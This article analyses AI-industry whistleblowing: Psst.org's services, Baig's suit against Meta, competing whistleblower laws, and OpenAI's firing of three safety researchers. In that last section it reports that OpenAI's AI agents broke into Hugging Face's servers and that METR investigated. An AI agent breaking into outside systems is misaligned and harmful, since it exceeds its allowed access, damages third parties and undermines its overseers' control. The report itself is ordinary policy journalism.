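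By late October 2026 Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports Meta's argument that Baig was repeating theories the court had already rejected, and that he still had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports. Few engineers could have afforded more than a year in court against one of the world's richest companies. Baig's lawyers have kept his case going for free, but they have not yet won him anything.

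The difference between Baig's experience and that of the two groups may have more to do with who still had a job to lose than with the protection of acting in a group. Alpine and the three women from The Knot had already left their employers when they went public, so nobody could fire them. Baig was still at WhatsApp when he made his reports, and the bad reviews began about two years before Psst was founded.

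### About 100 requests and one known match

Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, Gibson told GIJN. Of these, 55 came through the test version of the Safe. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority of new clients wanted to stay anonymous. The named whistleblowers are therefore unusual among the people Psst helps, and most of its work probably never becomes public.

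About two requests a week is a respectable start for a new organisation, and it supports the claim that tech workers want independent legal advice and have trouble getting it elsewhere. The number of requests does not measure the quality of the advice. Some clients may have decided, after talking to a lawyer, not to disclose anything, which could be an excellent result for them but would not appear in the news.

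There is much less evidence for matching. Gibson said the system had found at least one employee whose concerns and information resembled those of an anonymous colleague. She could not give details, so it is unclear whether the two ever spoke or acted together. She also said Psst needed to make more people aware of the feature.

One match is about what a pool this small should produce. If 27 of the 55 left their deposits to wait for a match, and these were spread evenly over 50 employers and ten types of concern, there would be 351 possible pairs. Each pair would have a 1 in 500 chance of sharing both an employer and a concern, so the expected number of matches would be about 0.7. Twice as many deposits would make 1,431 pairs and about 2.9 expected matches. The numbers of employers and concerns are invented, and real deposits would cluster at a few large companies, which would make matches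 more likely. Still, the first-year figures give no reason to think that matching has failed and little reason to think that it works.

Gibson hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year and for more use of matching. The February 2026 announcement of her appointment, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director*, contains no newer count and no budget or staff numbers. Psst appears to be small, since the announcement lists its board chair, the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman, as the press contact, and Baig's lawsuit needed an outside law firm. Psst's services are free to clients, so to handle more cases it would have to find more donors or more firms willing to work without charging the client.

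Language also limits Psst's reach. GIJN found that Psst offered its service only in English and only for disclosures about technology companies and government agencies. It has gone beyond the second limit at least once, when it supported John Williams, who told ProPublica about the inner workings of two American militias. The language limit matters more for AI, because many of the people who label data and moderate content for American companies live outside the United States. Gibson knows this workforce from her earlier support for Daniel Motaung in Kenya. An English-speaking moderator in Nairobi could use the Safe, but a moderator who writes only in Spanish or Portuguese would struggle to describe a concern well enough for a lawyer to assess it.

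### Whether good internal channels would be enough

Companies can reasonably reply that there would be little need for outside lawyers or encrypted deposit boxes if staff could raise concerns safely at work and managers acted on them. The people who run a system can usually fix it faster than a regulator, and they can discuss it without exposing trade secrets.

Microsoft's experience offers some support for this view. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Grist that staff pressure had helped bring about its 2020 climate goals. Bill Weihl, a former sustainability director at Facebook and Google who now runs an advocacy group, credits Microsoft employees with getting the company to back the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American clean energy law of 2022. The same employees got much less when they asked Microsoft to give up profitable contracts. Internal persuasion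 seems to have worked best when agreeing cost the company little.

Whistleblowers have generally tried the internal route already, which is the usual evidence on the other side. In most of AIWI's case studies, the insider first complained within the company, and Alpine and Baig did so for years. These cases show that outside disclosure is rarely a first resort, but they are poor evidence of how often internal channels fail, because an employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem doesn't become a whistleblower or the subject of a case study.

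A better argument for outside help is that employees cannot tell in advance whether a channel is good. OpenAI's ban on retaliation and Anthropic's promise not to block safety-related whistleblowing are real improvements on the exit agreements of 2024. But Baig's dispute with Meta is about motive, since Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance and he says it was for speaking up. A company that breaks its rule against retaliation will rarely admit it, so the employee needs an outside party to decide who is right and a lawyer to argue the case. A worker deciding whether to go to a government agency, as OpenAI's policy allows, would also be unwise to rely on the company's lawyers, because they represent the company.

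Psst may be too wary of internal reporting channels. When GIJN tried out the Safe, it found that Psst advised users to consider avoiding HR hotlines. That is sensible for someone whose complaint is about the people who run the hotline, or whose identity would be obvious from the details. For a more ordinary safety problem, it could delay a repair that a competent manager would have made within days. The right choice depends on the company and the concern, and an hour with an independent lawyer makes it easier to choose well. Outside advice can also support good internal channels, since a lawyer who trusts a company's process can tell a nervous client to use it.

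## The whistleblower law that Gibson and her co-authors propose

In June 2025, Gibson and four co-authors proposed a federal law for AI workers whose warnings, like Baig's, don't fit existing law well. Her co-authors were Claudia Wilson of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, Kristin Brown of Psst, Abra Ganz of the think tank Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Karl Koch, who founded AIWI.

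### The gap in existing law

Congress has mostly protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Wilson and colleagues list federal laws for workers in aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining. AI workers have no such law, so they have to fit their concerns into laws written for other purposes.

The main laws an AI engineer might use are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which Baig sued, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial misconduct to the SEC or the regulator of commodity markets. The engineer can use them only by arguing that the company misled investors about safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company had promised nothing, its staff couldn't make even that argument, however hazardous the model it developed. They say the 2024 OpenAI complaint made this argument, although the part that became public was about the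 company's agreements with staff.

State law has similar limits. In 44 states a worker can challenge a dismissal that violates public policy, but courts have required whistleblowers to name a specific law that someone broke, and much dangerous AI development breaks no law. New York's protection is broader and covers reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety.

The authors also quote an anonymous survey of AI employees. One respondent knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, so the survey doesn't show how common this confusion is.

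### The seven requirements

The authors want a law with these provisions:

1. Employers may not stop staff from telling the company or the government about anything they reasonably believe breaks the law, poses a significant risk to public welfare or violates the company's public commitments.
2. Employers may not retaliate against people who make such disclosures or who refuse work they reasonably believe to be illegal or seriously dangerous. Once a whistleblower has made an initial case, the employer must show that its action had nothing to do with the disclosure.
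3. Contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers, board members and interns have the same rights, as does anyone who helps a whistleblower find legal or technical support.
4. No NDA, employment contract or agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration can override these rights.
5. Whistleblowers may give trade secrets to oversight bodies, but not to the public.
6. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower can take the case to federal court.
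7. Companies must inform their employees of these rights in a way that gets the message across.

This is more cautious than the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories also wanted the freedom to go public after other channels had failed.

Employers are likely to object to the "reasonable belief" standard because it protects people who turn out to be wrong. Gibson and her co-authors accept this because they would rather have some honest false alarms than miss a catastrophe. Whistleblower laws commonly use the same standard. The weaker part of the clause is "significant risk to public welfare", which they define broadly enough to include harm to individuals and the environment. It could cover a good deal of ordinary disagreement inside an AI company. The wording in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act seems better: "substantial and specific danger", a phrase that courts have been interpreting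 for decades.

Gibson and her co-authors included broken public commitments because the United States has few laws specifically about AI, so a company's own promises are often the only safety rules it has. Companies might respond by promising less, but under the proposal staff could still report a significant risk that no promise covered. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly urged California's policy advisers to protect people who disclose public safety risks even when no company policy has been violated.

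Contractors are on the list because they do much of the testing and auditing of AI systems. The protection for helpers would also benefit Psst, which employed two of the five authors. It would be just as useful to an engineer who introduced a worried colleague to a lawyer.

The rule on burden of proof would help dismissed workers, who rarely have access to the discussions behind their dismissal. It would not help all of them, because a worker must still make an initial case before the employer has to prove anything. OSHA decided that Baig had not made one.

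### What the authors infer from Boeing

The case for the 180-day rule comes from aviation, where a federal law, AIR21, forbids retaliation against people who raise air safety concerns with their employer or the government. Wilson and colleagues praise the law for letting employees refuse work they reasonably believe is unlawful, which can stop a hazard while someone investigates.

They are much more critical of its enforcement. An aviation worker has 90 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA. John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, filed one and waited nearly four years for the investigation to end. Another three years passed before he gave his deposition, and he took his own life on its third day. Gibson and her co-authors conclude that the process keeps people waiting too long and harms their finances and mental health. Their rule would have let Barnett go to court about three years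 sooner. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, adds in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a whistleblower in federal court can have a jury decide the case instead of a single judge.

After the death of a second Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, ten more employees came forward. The authors infer that each had seen hazards without knowing about the others, so nobody could tell the whole story, and that Boeing would have found a group harder to dismiss. The Psst Safe is based on this reasoning, but the evidence is thin, because the paper relies on a lawyer's statement to Fortune and doesn't establish what the ten knew about one another. None of the seven requirements would have put them in touch, although the protection for helpers would make it safer for someone else to do so.

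Boeing is also a warning against expecting too much from legislation. Its employees already had a whistleblower law written for their industry.

### Trade secrets

Companies often object that whistleblower laws let staff give away trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that an insider can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the test works. Someone who must reveal a secret can give it to the authorities, where competitors won't see it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already allows this when someone reports a legal violation. Wilson and colleagues also cite a federal rule on hazardous chemicals that requires employers to make trade secrets available for accident investigations and safety audits. They found few whistleblowers who had harmed a company by revealing its secrets. In those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood-testing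 technology did not work.

The distinction between results and methods doesn't help when the concern is about the method. Suppose a lab tests whether its model can help build biological weapons, but uses questions so easy to refuse that any model would pass. An engineer who reported only the result would make the model look safe. To explain her concern, she would have to describe the test, and Gibson and her co-authors accept that safety processes can be trade secrets.

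Their reply then depends entirely on confidential disclosure to the government. That answer is reasonable only if Congress also adopts their fifth requirement, because the existing exemption covers legal violations and a badly designed test may not break the law. Officials would also have to keep the information secret. The authors call a leak to a competitor "highly unlikely" but give no evidence on how often agencies leak.

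SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, deals with part of this problem. It exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing them. The federal bill has no clause on trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employer could argue that an engineer who revealed a trade secret about a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully and lost her protection.

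### SB 53 and the federal bill

At the October 2025 webinar, Gibson called SB 53's protections "limited" and "ambiguous". Wick reports that Gibson objected that they cover only people "working on catastrophic risk" and leave out contractors.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), confirms most of this. It lets "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, report a danger even if it breaks no law. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

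LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that "covered employee" could mean either a large share of a lab's staff or only a few members of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. It also notes that the threshold, read literally, would exclude a risk of 49 deaths. Several early supporters regretted how much the enacted version had limited the protections, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

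Gibson's summary leaves out an important strength. Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so for promises in those frameworks, California has adopted much of what Gibson and her co-authors wanted. But while a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its framework, the state fine for retaliating against the employee who reported it is only $10,000 at most, though the employee can also sue.

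Wilson and colleagues endorse the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which meets several but not all of their requirements. It covers independent contractors, overrides contracts that waive its protections and allows cases to move to federal court after 180 days. It does not mention public commitments or require companies to tell staff about their rights.

| | 2025 proposal | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
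|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers, board members, interns and helpers | Employees, but only "covered employees" for dangers that break no law | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of state or federal law; significant risks to public welfare | Violations of law, including SB 53; catastrophic risks | AI-related violations of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
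| Broken safety promises | Yes | Yes, if the promise is in a large developer's published framework | Not in themselves |
| Who can receive the report | The employer or the government | Managers, colleagues with authority to act, or the government | Managers, others at the employer with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Burden of proof | After an initial case, the employer must show its action was unrelated | If the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same rule as SB 53, borrowed from AIR21 |
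| Route to court | Federal court if the Labor Department takes over 180 days | State court | Federal court, with a jury, if the Labor Department takes over 180 days |
| Duty to inform staff | Yes | Yes, for covered employees | No |
| Status | Proposal | In force since January 2026 | Bill |

The federal bill gives whistleblowers years to sue, but they have to complain to the Labor Department first, under AIR21's procedures. If those procedures include the 90-day deadline, someone who waited four months to complain could lose the right to sue as well.

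### A skipped test under the three texts

In a hypothetical case, a large AI lab promises in its published safety framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing the model. An independent contractor discovers that the lab released a model without running the test. She tells her manager and then the authorities, and the lab ends her contract the following week.

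The 2025 proposal would clearly protect her. It covers contractors, and she would only have to show that she reasonably believed the lab had broken a public commitment. She would not need to prove that the model was dangerous.

The lab has probably broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. The law's whistleblower provisions would have protected an ordinary employee who found the same thing, but they don't protect the contractor because she is not an employee. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat her as an employee.

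The federal bill covers contractors, but the only legal violations it covers are federal, and skipping the test broke a California law. She could argue that the lab had deceived consumers, which federal trade law forbids. Otherwise she would have to show that she reasonably believed the lab had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. That is hard without the test that might have revealed the danger. Evidence from an earlier model would help her, but the lab could still argue that another check was an appropriate response.

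### The 2026 amendments and the bill's progress

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (July 2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend that the bill also cover violations of state AI laws. Ganz and Koch are among the paper's four authors, but Gibson is not. Covering state laws would fix the contractor's problem, because the contractor could rely on the breach of SB 53 and use the federal bill's protection for contractors. The amendments don't add broken commitments in general, so breaking a promise made outside a legally required framework would still not be covered.

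The same authors would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". As the bill stands, a whistleblower may have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The deletion would leave the older test of a substantial and specific danger. This is probably their most valuable suggestion, because it would simplify the law and keep wording that courts already know.

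They also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum fine for retaliation. Other amendments would:

- count equity explicitly as part of lost pay, which matters because 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic comes from equity, according to self-reported figures
- treat withdrawal of a worker's visa sponsorship as a form of retaliation
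- forbid agreements that discourage reporting, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does
- let a court protect a worker's job while the case continues
- protect people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent

The last of these comes close to the Right to Warn signatories' fourth request and goes beyond the 2025 paper. The authors acknowledge that it would be unprecedented in the United States.

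Another amendment would create a presumption of retaliation whenever an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, unless the employer could show otherwise. This might have mattered in a case that Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the amendment, OpenAI would have had to prove that explanation if her objections had counted as protected disclosures. The presumption could also help a worker who expected to be fired anyway and made a report to delay it, but the employer could produce its earlier records.

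The bill was referred to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, and a year later BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, still listed that as the latest action. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees in October, while they were still working on the defence bill. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted the protections in either form.

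Federal legislation would matter more if California's law were weakened. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a 2026 Bloomberg Government article by two whistleblower lawyers, notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI regulation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

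The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

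OpenAI has a fair point that permission to talk to an evaluator doesn't cover sharing everything. But it has not said publicly what the three shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissing them was justified.

Even if everything they told METR concerned a grave danger, the three texts would give them little protection. METR is neither their employer nor part of the government, so Wilson and colleagues would class the disclosures as public, and their proposal does not protect public disclosures. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients either. The federal bill is slightly broader, because it protects reports to an "individual working for the employer" who the whistleblower reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct. A lawyer could argue that METR's staff fitted this description while investigating the break-in for OpenAI, although METR's independence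 would make the argument harder to win.

As Korbak pointed out, talking to METR was part of his job, which could create another difficulty. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that employers may argue that safety researchers who raise concerns as part of their work are merely doing their jobs. It recommends protecting such disclosures explicitly, which none of the three texts does.

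The July amendments would extend the federal bill to outside evaluators who have access to a company's systems under a written agreement. A METR researcher could safely report OpenAI to Congress. An OpenAI researcher who spoke to METR would still have to meet the conditions for going public to be protected. Under current law, OpenAI's staff would be safer taking a concern to a manager or to California's attorney general, if it involved a breach of the law or, for covered employees, a catastrophic risk.
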